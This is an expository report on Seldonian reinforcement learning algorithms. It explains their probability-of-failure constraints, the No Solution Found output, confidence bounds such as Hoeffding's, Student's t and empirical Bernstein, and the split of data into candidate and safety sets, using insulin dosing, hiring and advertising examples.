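# Seldonian reinforcement learning: algorithms that return safe policies with high probability

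## The problem Seldonian algorithms address

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that limits the probability of a bad result. The user defines undesirable behaviour and sets the highest acceptable probability of it, say 5 percent. The algorithm's designer must ensure that, for any definition and limit the user picks, the probability of returning a result that behaves that way stays within the limit. When the data cannot support enough confidence, the algorithm returns no result and the existing arrangement stays in place. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) gives the standard statement of the idea. The idea applies to programs that predict as well as programs that act, but it grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions.

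### Learning as a search

Most machine learning has the same shape. There is a set of possible outputs, or solutions, which might be straight lines for predicting one number from another, or rules for dosing a drug. An objective gives each solution a score, and the algorithm looks for the solution with the highest one:

$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} f(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a solution, $\Theta$ is the set of solutions under consideration and $f$ is the objective. Suppose an employer wants a line that predicts job applicants' ability from the quality of their résumés. The objective could be the negative of the average squared prediction error, so that smaller errors score higher. That average covers all applicants, including future ones, so nobody can compute it. The algorithm instead estimates $f$ from the average squared error on past applicants. The estimate can make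 a solution look better than it is.

A person with type 1 diabetes must decide how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too much pushes blood sugar dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), and too little leaves it too high (hyperglycaemia). The right dose depends on the individual, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use records of one person's doses and blood sugar readings to look for a dosing rule that suits that person better.

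The dosing rule is a *policy*: a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. A *history* is the record of one complete run of a policy, here one day of meals, doses and readings. The *return* is a number that scores a history, larger being better. Researchers usually build it from a reward $R_t$ at each step $t$ of a history $H$ with $L$ steps:

$$G(H) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{t-1} R_t$$

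The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The same policy produces different histories on different days because meals and metabolism vary. The algorithm therefore measures a policy's quality by its *expected* return $f$, the average over all the histories the policy could produce, and tries to make $f$ large.

Seldonian reinforcement learning mostly concerns cases where the algorithm cannot experiment. A policy is already in use, such as a doctor's habits or a pump's factory settings, and records of what happened under it serve as *offline data*. The policy that produced the records is the *baseline policy*. The algorithm must use the records alone to propose a replacement that no one has tried. The motivating example in Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), is the treatment of a disease that is sometimes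 fatal. Doctors already follow a policy for treating it, and Thomas argues that a new policy is safe to deploy only given high confidence that it is at least as good.

### Why users cannot forbid the bad solutions

Dangerous solutions can be removed from $\Theta$ before the search begins only if someone can identify them. When a neural network controls a robot, for example, each solution is one setting of the network's many numerical weights. The user may want to exclude every setting that would lead the robot to injure a person, but no one can tell which settings those are by looking at the weights. Some earlier reinforcement learning methods, including one by Thomas, do restrict the search to a safe set of policies, but Thomas and colleagues concede that such methods sidestep the problem by assuming that the user already has the set.

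Users can usually recognise a bad outcome after it happens. A medical researcher can look at a patient's blood sugar trace for a day and mark where it fell too low, but cannot tell which settings of the dose calculator would make such days more frequent, because that depends on details of the patient's metabolism that nobody has measured.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that the difficulty arises even with a straight line, which has only two adjustable numbers. They invented a population of job applicants in two groups of equal size, A and B. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3, and an applicant's résumé score is their true aptitude plus random noise. The line predicts aptitude from the résumé score alone. They measured discrimination as the average amount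 by which the line over-predicts for group A, minus the same figure for group B. The line may predict higher aptitude for A on average, since A's aptitude is higher, but it counts as discriminating if it rates one group too high and the other too low.

They drew 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each and fitted a line to each set by ordinary least squares. The measure averaged −0.67, a large bias in favour of group B. Even unlimited data would not remove this bias, because résumé scores are noisy and the line with the smallest squared error therefore predicts two-thirds of the résumé score. On average, it predicts 0.67 for group A, a third of a point below the true value of 1, and −0.67 for group B, a third of a point above the true value of −1.

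The bias comes from the objective, because the line with the least squared error is not the line with the least discrimination. The usual causes are absent, since the groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and the line does not use group membership. To forbid the discriminatory lines, a user would need to know how aptitude and résumé quality vary in each group, but the user has only the 1,000 records.

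### Why a penalty does not settle it

A second remedy allows every solution but penalises bad behaviour. It subtracts a penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the original objective. If $\lambda$ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the algorithm sacrifices accuracy to reduce the penalty. In the résumé example, the smallest weight that would reduce average discrimination to 0.1 was about 4.9. Thomas and colleagues found this by running 1,000 trials, each on a new training set drawn from a population they had invented. An employer with only one set of records could not find the weight this way.

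The number 4.9 is also not meaningful by itself. A user can say that the two groups' average errors should differ by at most 0.1, because that figure is in the same units as the predictions. Choosing the right $\lambda$, however, requires a separate data analysis to work out how the squared error trades off against the discrimination measure in this population.

Even with a well-chosen weight, the algorithm can only penalise the discrimination it finds in the data, and a small data set may misrepresent the population. A line that shows no discrimination on the applicants in the data can still show a lot on new applicants. Fitting a separate line for each group can fail for the same reason. With enough data, this method removes the average gap, provided the employer knows each new applicant's group. But in 1,000 trials on a different invented population, with training data from only five people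 in each group, the discrimination measure averaged 0.42.

Penalties have a further problem in insulin treatment, because a policy can offset a penalty by scoring well enough elsewhere. Some trade-offs are acceptable in diabetes care. Long-term high insulin levels do some harm, so a doctor might accept slightly worse blood sugar control in return for smaller doses. But Thomas and colleagues hold that no gain on the main objective justifies more frequent low blood sugar. In their simulated insulin experiment, an algorithm whose objective included a penalty for low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made it more common.

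A defender of penalties could reply that software might tune the weight automatically and then check the outcome statistically before releasing it. The authors agree, and say that such an algorithm would be an instance of what they propose. They object to leaving the tuning and checking to the user, who may be an expert in medicine or hiring but know little statistics. They want the algorithm's designer to handle this work, while the user still specifies what behaviour is unacceptable and how much risk of it to accept.

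### Confidence bounds

A designer who takes on that job can use a *confidence bound* to allow for the luck of the sample. An average computed from data is an estimate, which may be above or below the true value. A 95 percent lower confidence bound is a more conservative number, computed from the same data by a method that puts it at or below the true value in at least 95 percent of the data sets one might have drawn. A 95 percent upper bound is computed so that it is at or above the true value in at least 95 percent of them. The bound is far from the estimate when there are few data or the data vary widely, and it moves closer as data accumulate.

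Thomas worked through an example from online advertising, in which a policy decides which of two classes of advertisement to show a visitor. A history is one visitor's sequence of up to ten visits, and the return counts clicks. The test used a simulator that Adobe had built from the records of a large firm's website. The policy in use drew clicks on 0.432 percent of visits. Thomas estimated that a new policy would draw clicks on 0.484 percent, using 100,000 recorded histories, none of which came from the new policy.

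That estimate alone is weak grounds for a switch, because estimates of an untried policy vary widely from one data set to the next. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) argued that a company facing the cost of a bad policy needs a statement of confidence along with the number. In the dissertation's example, the 95 percent lower bound was 0.447 percent. Since even this is higher than 0.432 percent, the data support the change. Two million new simulated histories then put the new policy's real rate at about 0.496 percent, above the bound. One success is little evidence of how often such bounds fail, but the example shows that the lower bound, rather than the estimate, must exceed 0.432 percent to justify a switch.

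### Origin and name

Seldonian algorithms began with this advertising work. In 2015 Philip Thomas, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research presented an algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that searches for a better policy and returns one only if it passes a test based on a confidence bound. The user sets a minimum expected return and the largest acceptable chance of falling short of it. At that stage "bad" could mean only a low return. The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues let the user supply other definitions, extended the approach from policies to prediction, and introduced the name. The *Science* paper followed two years later. The name honours Hari Seldon of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people. In UMass Amherst's *New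 Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas reads the stories as showing that these laws require certainty and so leave the robots paralysed, since no robot can be certain that its actions will hurt no one. Seldon instead reasons about safety in terms of probabilities.

Both the preprint and the *Science* paper state that the framework does not give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, and that it does not deal with undesirable behaviour the user never considered. If a user constrains hypoglycaemia but forgets the long-term effects of high insulin levels, the guarantee covers only hypoglycaemia. Thomas had already raised a form of this worry in the dissertation, quoting Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine "grants you what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". At the time, the only remedy Thomas knew of in the literature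 was to adjust the objective by trial and error. A Seldonian algorithm lets the user specify constraints as well as an objective, but the user still has to think of them.

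## Searching over algorithms and what the probability means

Ordinary machine learning searches for a good solution. Thomas and colleagues start one level higher, with a designer who is searching for a good algorithm. Their 2019 *Science* paper writes the designer's task as a *Seldonian optimization problem*:

$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad \text{for each } i \in \{1,\dots,n\}$$

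$D$ is the whole data set given to the algorithm, such as all 1,000 past applicants or every recorded day of one patient's doses and readings. An algorithm $a$ is a function from data sets to solutions, so $a(D)$ is the solution it returns for $D$. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms the designer is willing to consider. The objective $f$ now scores algorithms instead of solutions. In the résumé problem, $f(a)$ could be the negative of the squared prediction error, averaged over new applicants and over all the data sets the algorithm might receive.

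Each of the $n$ constraints has two parts. The function $g_i$ measures one kind of undesirable behaviour in a solution, and values at or below zero are acceptable. The number $\delta_i$ is the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a solution with $g_i$ above zero. For example, if $d(\theta)$ is the discrimination measure for the line $\theta$, an employer who accepts at most 0.1 in either direction can use $g(\theta) = |d(\theta)| - 0.1$. A line with $d = 0.3$ then has $g = 0.2$ and is unacceptable, while a line with $d = 0.04$ has $g = -0.06$ and is acceptable.

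### What is random

The data set $D$ is the only random thing in the constraint. If a different thousand people had applied, the algorithm would have returned a different line, so both $a(D)$ and $g(a(D))$ are random. But for any particular line $\theta$, $g(\theta)$ is a fixed, though unknown, number. Some algorithms also draw random numbers as they run, and the definition counts those numbers as part of $D$.

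Thomas and colleagues say that the meaning of the probability in the constraint is a common point of confusion. They explain it by imagining that the algorithm is run on each of many complete data sets drawn from the same source. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most about 50 in every 1,000 runs should return a solution that behaves unacceptably.

$\delta$ limits the proportion of data sets on which the algorithm returns a solution that violates the constraint, not the rate of harm. A rate of harm can appear inside $g$, however. The supplement to the 2019 paper gives the example of a hospital that wants a program to classify tumours. The user defines $g$ to be at or below zero exactly when the program has at most a 0.1 percent chance of calling a malignant tumour benign. If $\delta = 0.05$, then on up to 5 percent of data sets the algorithm may return a program that misses more than 0.1 percent of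 malignant tumours, and the constraint doesn't limit how many more.

Everyday wording makes the two numbers easy to confuse. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a Seldonian constraint with the sentence "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". This could describe a policy that harms up to 5 percent of patients, or an algorithm that returns an unacceptable policy on up to 5 percent of data sets.

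### The designer's work and the user's

The designer works on the problem once, on paper, before any user has data. The designer does not yet know where the data will come from or which behaviour the user will want to forbid, and therefore fixes a class of permitted functions $g$ and builds an algorithm that respects the constraint for every $g$ in the class.

| Item | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm $a$, and the set $\mathcal{A}$ it comes from | Designer |
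| The objective $f$ and the set of solutions $\Theta$ | Designer, who may leave some of the choice to the user |
| What kind of records $D$ contains | Designer |
| Which functions $g$ the algorithm can accept | Designer |
| The particular $g_i$ | User |
| The limits $\delta_i$ | User |

The designer also has to give the user a practical way to specify $g$. In the insulin application, the user only has to recognise a bad day. Let $r'(H)$ be −1 if the history $H$ contains hypoglycaemia and 0 if it does not, and let $\theta_0$ be the baseline policy. The algorithm uses

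$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r'(H) \mid \theta_0] - \mathbb{E}[r'(H) \mid \theta]$$

Each average is the negative of the fraction of days with hypoglycaemia, so $g(\theta)$ is the fraction under the new policy minus the fraction under the baseline. If hypoglycaemia occurs on 10 percent of days now and would occur on 12 percent under the new policy, $g$ is 0.02 and the new policy is unacceptable. The user does not need to know either percentage. For yes-or-no predictions, the designers built a different interface where the user types a formula. An example from UMass Amherst is |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which requires the false negative rates for men and women to be within 0.1 of each other.

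Finding the best algorithm in $\mathcal{A}$ is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian* if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to score well, though not necessarily best, on $f$. The designer has to prove that the algorithm satisfies the constraints without knowing the distribution of the data, which calls for conservative statistical tools such as Hoeffding's inequality. *Quasi-Seldonian* algorithms need less data because they rely on approximations.

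### Two formulations that fail

The Seldonian framework constrains the algorithm, although users care about the solution it returns. The supplement to the 2019 paper considers two more direct formulations and rejects both.

Let $S$ be the set of safe solutions. A fixed solution $\theta$ is either in $S$ or not, so $\Pr(\theta \in S)$ is either 1 or 0. For example, a particular dosing rule either increases this patient's hypoglycaemia or does not. Requiring $\Pr(\theta \in S) \ge 1 - \delta$ therefore admits only the members of $S$, whether the required probability is 95 percent or 50 percent. To find the best $\theta$ that meets the requirement, the user would still need to know which solutions are safe.

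The other formulation replaces the probability with a degree of belief that the algorithm computes from the data. It allows every $\theta$ for which the belief that $\theta$ is safe is at least $1 - \delta$. For example, the algorithm might test each policy with a 95 percent confidence bound and return the highest-scoring policy that passes. Each test is sound by itself, but because the algorithm runs many of them, the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes can exceed 5 percent.

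The *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality, limits how far the errors can add up. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$\Pr(E_1 \text{ or } E_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } E_k) \le \Pr(E_1) + \Pr(E_2) + \dots + \Pr(E_k)$$

Suppose that all $k$ policies under consideration are unsafe, and that each has a probability of up to $\delta$ of passing the safety test by chance. The algorithm returns an unsafe policy whenever at least one of them passes, so the probability of that can be as high as $k\delta$, capped at 1. Thomas and colleagues write this limit as $\min\{1, \delta|\Theta|\}$, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of solutions.

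With five unsafe policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 25 percent. The algorithm reaches it if each policy passes on a different 5 percent of data sets. If the errors are independent, some overlap, and the probability that at least one unsafe policy passes is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 percent. With 20 unsafe policies, the limit is 100 percent and the probability for independent errors is about 64 percent. There are infinitely many straight lines, so the formula gives no useful limit for the résumé problem.

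Having safe policies among the candidates does not necessarily help, because the search does not pick at random from those that pass. Prinster and colleagues point out that choosing the most ambitious candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk the data understate. They connect this with the *optimizer's curse*, in which the estimate that wins a comparison tends to be too optimistic even if every estimate is right on average.

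The chance of error stays limited if the confidence bounds hold for all candidates at once. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide $\delta$ among the tests. If each of twenty tests errs with probability 0.25 percent, the chance that at least one errs is at most 5 percent. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) do this in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* when they choose among ready-made policies for a robot that must work with unfamiliar teammates. They write their constraint as a probability about a fixed policy, the form the 2019 supplement rejects, but their algorithm tests each of its $\ell$ candidates at level $\delta/\ell$, which limits the chance of returning an unsafe policy.

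*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) gives a more general result. If the lower bounds on how much each policy improves on the current one all hold simultaneously with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, then any rule for choosing among the policies that pass is safe with at least that probability, however heavily the rule relies on the data. Bounds that are valid only one at a time don't guarantee this. Requiring the bounds to hold simultaneously makes the tests stricter, so they need more data.

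The Seldonian constraint applies to $a(D)$, the one solution left at the end of the search, so any errors that the search introduces count against $\delta$. The constraint does not prescribe any of these repairs. The designer can divide $\delta$ among many candidates, or test a single candidate on data that the search did not use.

### Constraints hold one at a time

The same arithmetic applies when a user sets several constraints. In the Seldonian optimization problem, "for each $i$" stands outside the probability, so the limit on the probability of failure applies to each constraint separately. Suppose a user limits both low and high blood sugar, with $\delta = 0.05$ for each. The algorithm may return a policy that violates the first limit on 5 percent of data sets and one that violates the second on a different 5 percent, so the policy would violate at least one limit on 10 percent of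 data sets. With ten such constraints, the figure could be 50 percent.

A user who wants both limits to hold together with 95 percent probability can set each $\delta$ to 0.025. Alternatively, Thomas and colleagues' 2017 preprint merges the constraints into a single function that equals 0 when both hold and 1 otherwise. But some algorithms cannot accept such a function. The insulin algorithm, for example, needs a $g$ that is a difference between two averages.

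### No Solution Found

Some requests are impossible for any algorithm to meet. A user may supply too little data for the confidence they want, such as ten days of readings for 99 percent confidence. Other requests are impossible with any amount of data. In the résumé population, average aptitude differs between the groups by 2 points, so a line that equalizes either the groups' average errors or their average predictions must leave a 2-point difference in the other. No line can satisfy an employer who wants both differences below 0.1.

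For such cases Thomas and colleagues add another possible output, *No Solution Found*, to $\Theta$ and stipulate that $g_i(\text{No Solution Found}) \le 0$ for every constraint. (The 2017 preprint mistakenly reverses this inequality.) The user cannot tell from this output alone whether the constraints conflict or the data are too few. The 2019 supplement lists how to explain this to the user among its open questions.

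The stipulation makes sense when the baseline that stays in use is acceptable. For the insulin constraint, the inequality actually holds for the baseline policy $\theta_0$, with $g(\theta_0) = 0$, because the user asked only that hypoglycaemia not increase. If the baseline often causes hypoglycaemia, No Solution Found leaves the patient on that policy, and the constraint still holds.

A constraint with an absolute limit is more troublesome. Suppose an employer's current screening method has a difference of 0.5 between the groups' average errors, and the employer asks for a line that reduces it to at most 0.1. If the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the employer keeps using the old method, whose difference is five times the limit, but the run still counts as acceptable under the formula.

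Keeping the current version of a program when its replacements fail can prolong a known fault. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check permissions before an action goes ahead. They collected 42 programs that had become faulty and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each to write two replacements for every program. Tests rejected the faulty program and both replacements in 6 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while going back to the original, correct version restored safety. These systems were not Seldonian algorithms, but in both settings rejecting a bad replacement protects people only if whatever stays in use is itself acceptable. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the fallback against current conditions and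 pausing the system if no version passes.

In other applications there is no existing arrangement, and someone must decide anyway. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not suit those.

Under this stipulation, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns No Solution Found never returns anything unacceptable. It therefore satisfies every constraint, even with $\delta = 0$, and is trivially Seldonian, so an algorithm can be Seldonian without being useful. The objective $f$ is meant to give this algorithm a low score and so push designers towards algorithms that return solutions more often.

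### How safe is a policy the algorithm has returned?

Because No Solution Found counts as acceptable, an algorithm can meet its constraint even if most of the policies it returns are unsafe. In an example invented for this report, an algorithm returns an unsafe policy on 4 percent of data sets, a safe policy on 1 percent, and No Solution Found on the remaining 95 percent. Its chance of returning an unsafe policy is 4 percent, so it meets the constraint with $\delta = 0.05$. But four out of five of the policies it returns are unsafe, so a doctor who knows only that the algorithm has returned a policy should put the chance that it is unsafe at 80 percent.

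The general relation is

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{returned}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{returned and unsafe})}{\Pr(\text{returned})} \le \frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{returned})}$$

If the algorithm returned a policy on 95 percent of data sets, the right-hand side would be 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent, and the distinction would hardly matter, but it does matter when the algorithm rarely returns one.

Numbers like those in the example can arise even if the designer makes no mistake. Suppose the search proposes an unsafe policy on 80 percent of data sets, and there is so little data that the test passes 5 percent of proposals whether or not they are safe. Unsafe policies then pass on 4 percent of data sets (5 percent of 80 percent) and safe ones on 1 percent (5 percent of 20 percent). Similarly, when a disease is rare, most positive results from even a fairly accurate screening test are false.

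Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, draw the same distinction for a related method. A ride-hailing company pays drivers extra to work in certain zones, and the payments may draw drivers away from neighbouring zones where riders already wait longest. The method picks a set of zones only if a confidence bound shows that the loss to underserved zones stays within a tolerance, and otherwise it changes nothing. When data are plentiful, their theorem limits the share of all runs in which the method picks an unsafe set. They note that the share can exceed this limit when counted only among runs that pick a set, and they report both shares.

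In their simulation, built from New York trip records, the gap was small. When the losses fell only on underserved zones, the method changed nothing in about a quarter of runs, and 2 of its 3,571 selections were unsafe. A rule that used the estimate without a confidence bound made unsafe selections 16 percent of the time.

A user with one data set sees one output and cannot tell how often the algorithm would have returned a policy on other data. Designers can estimate that frequency in simulation, and the 2019 paper plots it beside the failure rate. Summaries of the guarantee tend to omit this frequency. For example, Prinster and colleagues write that the deployed policy satisfies the constraints with probability at least $1 - \delta$. That is accurate only if the baseline is acceptable and the runs in which it stays deployed are counted.

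### Chance constraints and PAC learning

Operations researchers have put probabilities into constraints since 1959, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced *chance constraints*. A chance-constrained problem asks for the solution with the lowest cost $f(\theta)$ subject to

$$\Pr\big(g_i(\theta, W_i) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i$$

This constraint looks almost the same as the Seldonian one, but the random quantity is $W_i$, the conditions that the solution will meet in use. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a neural network will control a robot tomorrow, $W$ is the robot's environment, and $g(\theta, W)$ is above zero if the robot harms someone there. With $\delta = 0.001$, the constraint allows networks with at most a one in 1,000 chance of harming someone. The network is fixed and only its environment is random, whereas in a Seldonian constraint the solution varies because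 it depends on random data.

The user normally has to know the distribution of $W$ to find out which networks qualify. Some versions of the method need only samples or a set of distributions that includes the right one. Thomas and colleagues report that these versions tend to rely on strong assumptions about the problem's structure, and know of none that can handle the résumé example.

A user can have both kinds of probability by putting the chance constraint inside $g$. Setting $g(\theta) = \Pr_W(\text{harm under } \theta) - \varepsilon$ turns the Seldonian constraint into

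$$\Pr_D\Big(\Pr_W\big(\text{harm under } a(D)\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The outer probability is over data sets, and the inner one is over future conditions. *SMC-ES* (2026), which describes a method for designing control policies, aims for a guarantee of this form: with confidence at least $1 - \delta$, the policy has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of meeting a scenario in which it breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a stated minimum reward.

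*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a standard framework in machine learning theory, has the same two layers. In its simplest form, a PAC guarantee means that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the training data, the algorithm returns a prediction rule whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. "Probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$. Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantees as similar in spirit.

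A PAC guarantee concerns prediction error, which the algorithm is also trying to reduce, while a Seldonian constraint can concern something that conflicts with the objective. In the résumé example, avoiding discrimination conflicts with reducing squared error. A PAC result also normally includes the number of examples needed to learn a good rule, but a Seldonian constraint doesn't, since an algorithm may return No Solution Found however much data it receives. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues listed as an open question whether their general-purpose algorithm would eventually stop returning No Solution Found, given unlimited data and a solution that satisfies the constraint by some margin.

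## Choosing a candidate and testing it

The usual design for a Seldonian algorithm tests a single candidate on data that the search never used. The regression algorithm in Thomas and colleagues' 2019 supplement works in four steps:

1. Split the data into *candidate data* $D_1$ (20 percent) and *safety data* $D_2$ (80 percent).
2. Using $D_1$ alone, choose one solution that scores well on the objective and looks likely to pass the test. This is the *candidate solution* $\theta_c$.
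3. Using $D_2$ alone, compute an upper confidence bound on $g(\theta_c)$. This is the *safety test*.
4. Return $\theta_c$ if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from UMass Amherst, cautions that this design is only one possible Seldonian algorithm, since any algorithm that meets the constraints qualifies.

The user supplies a function $\hat g$ that the safety test uses to measure $g$ on data. It turns the records into numbers whose expected value is $g(\theta)$. In the résumé problem, the algorithm pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B and subtracts the line's over-prediction for the B applicant from its over-prediction for the A applicant. The average over many pairs estimates the discrimination measure $d$. The limit is 0.1 in either direction, so both $d$ and $-d$ must be at most 0.1. The algorithm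 bounds each separately and allows each bound an error probability of $\delta/2$.

### Why the search must not see the safety data

A confidence bound keeps its stated error rate as long as the choice of solution does not depend on the data in the bound. The candidate depends on $D_1$, but $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold different people. Once $D_1$ has settled the candidate, $D_2$ is a fresh sample. If $U$ is the upper bound from $D_2$, then for every possible $D_1$

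$$\Pr\big(U < g(\theta_c) \mid D_1\big) \le \delta$$

The algorithm returns an unacceptable solution only if $g(\theta_c) > 0$ and $U \le 0$. In that case $U < g(\theta_c)$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ for any given $D_1$. The probability of returning an unacceptable solution is therefore also at most $\delta$ over random draws of the whole data set.

This argument doesn't depend on how the search works. A bad search leads to more No Solution Found results, but it doesn't make the algorithm less safe. If the search used $D_2$, however, the optimizer's curse would apply and the bound would tend to be too low.

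If a user gets No Solution Found and tries again on the same safety data, the chances of error add up, just as they do when an algorithm tests several candidates. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* therefore requires entirely new safety data for the next run. It lists the reuse of old safety data as an open problem and suggests that confidence sequences and the reusable holdout might help. Confidence sequences are bounds that stay valid no matter how often one checks them as data accumulate, and the reusable holdout limits how much each test reveals about the held-out data.

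### Hoeffding's bound and the t bound

Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ be the numbers that $\hat g$ produces from the safety data, and let $\bar Z$ be their average. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true mean that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\bar Z + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $b$ is the length of an interval that is sure to contain every value. The values must be independent, and the user must know $b$, but the distribution can have any shape.

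The alternative uses Student's t statistic:

$$\bar Z + \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a percentile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 when $\delta = 0.05$ and $m$ is large. The bound assumes that $\bar Z$ is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this is nearly true for large samples, but it is rarely exactly true with real data.

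Suppose the values span a range of 1, and 1,000 of them have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The user wants the true mean to be at most 0.05, with $\delta = 0.05$. Hoeffding's bound adds $\sqrt{\ln 20/2000} \approx 0.039$ to the average, which gives 0.059, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. The t bound adds about 0.005, which gives 0.025, so the algorithm returns the candidate. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, accepting this candidate would take about 1,660 values with Hoeffding's bound and about 32 with the t bound.

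The gap is so wide because Hoeffding's bound doesn't depend on how much the values vary. It must hold even for the most spread-out distribution with a range of 1, which has half the values at each end and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation in the example is a fifth of that.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee rests on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that averages are exactly normally distributed. Their regression algorithm is Seldonian when it uses Hoeffding's bound and quasi-Seldonian when it uses the t bound, which only approximately limits the probability of returning an unacceptable solution to $\delta$. They defend this by noting that researchers routinely rely on t-tests, even in high-risk medical work. They also ask designers to state their assumptions openly. A designer should not call a t-based algorithm Seldonian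 by declaring that it is only for problems with exactly normal averages, because averages in real problems are only approximately normal. When harm is rare, the approximation can be poor, and a solution accepted on the basis of 32 values deserves little trust.

There are bounds between these extremes. Thomas and colleagues suggest the *empirical Bernstein bound* of Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, which uses the observed spread but needs no assumption of normality:

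$$\bar Z + \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}$$

| Bound | Value with 1,000 points | Result | Points needed to accept | Type of algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.059 | No Solution Found | about 1,660 | Seldonian |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.037 | Candidate returned | about 490 | Seldonian |
| Student's t | 0.025 | Candidate returned | about 32 | Quasi-Seldonian |

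Extra confidence requires fairly little additional data, since $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. With Hoeffding's bound, lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 2.3 times as much data. Extra precision requires more, since halving the gap between the average and the limit takes four times as much data.

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the required confidence, so it is also practical to test a shortlist instead of one candidate. Dividing $\delta = 0.05$ among twenty candidates only doubles the data that Hoeffding's bound needs. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which describes a method for choosing clinical actions, uses one part of the data to draw up a list of policies, freezes the list, and then tests every policy on separate data, with the permitted error divided among all the tests. Adding a policy after seeing others fail would require a new argument that the guarantee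 still holds. *StepCOPS* (2026) also splits the data when choosing among language-model policies. It trains and freezes the policies on one part and certifies them on the other.

### Predicting the result of the test

If candidate selection simply maximised the objective on $D_1$, the résumé algorithm would propose the least-squares line. That line's discrimination measure is about −0.67, so it would almost never pass. The search therefore considers only solutions that it predicts will pass. For the t bound, it solves

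$$\theta_c \in \arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta} \hat f(\theta, D_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\mu\big(\hat g(\theta,D_1)\big) + 2\,\frac{\hat\sigma\big(\hat g(\theta,D_1)\big)}{\sqrt{|D_2|}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,|D_2|-1} \le 0$$

$\hat f$ estimates the objective, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the values from the candidate data. The formula uses the sample size of the safety data, $|D_2|$, because the safety test will use that many values. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the safety test's formula applied to the candidate data.

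The factor matters when the objective and the constraint conflict. In the résumé problem, a fairer line is less accurate, so the search moves as close to the limit as the prediction allows. Without the factor, the predicted bound would end up almost exactly at zero, and even slightly unfavourable safety data would push the real bound above zero. The search also favours lines that happen to look better on the candidate data than they are. UMass Amherst's tutorial, which calls the doubling "a hack", reports that the plain prediction tends to be overconfident in such cases, probably because of overfitting.

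The earlier numbers show how much doubling helps. With 1,000 safety values and a 20/80 split, there are 250 candidate values. The t bound adds 0.005, so a candidate passes only if its average on the safety data is at most about 0.045. Without doubling, the search would accept a candidate whose average on the candidate data was also 0.045, and that candidate would pass about half the time. With doubling, the search accepts averages only up to 0.040, and a candidate at that limit passes about three times in four. Both pass rates ignore overfitting, which would lower them.

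The doubling does not affect the guarantee, which depends only on the safety test. A larger factor would lead the search to more cautious, less accurate solutions, while a smaller one would make the algorithm return No Solution Found more often.

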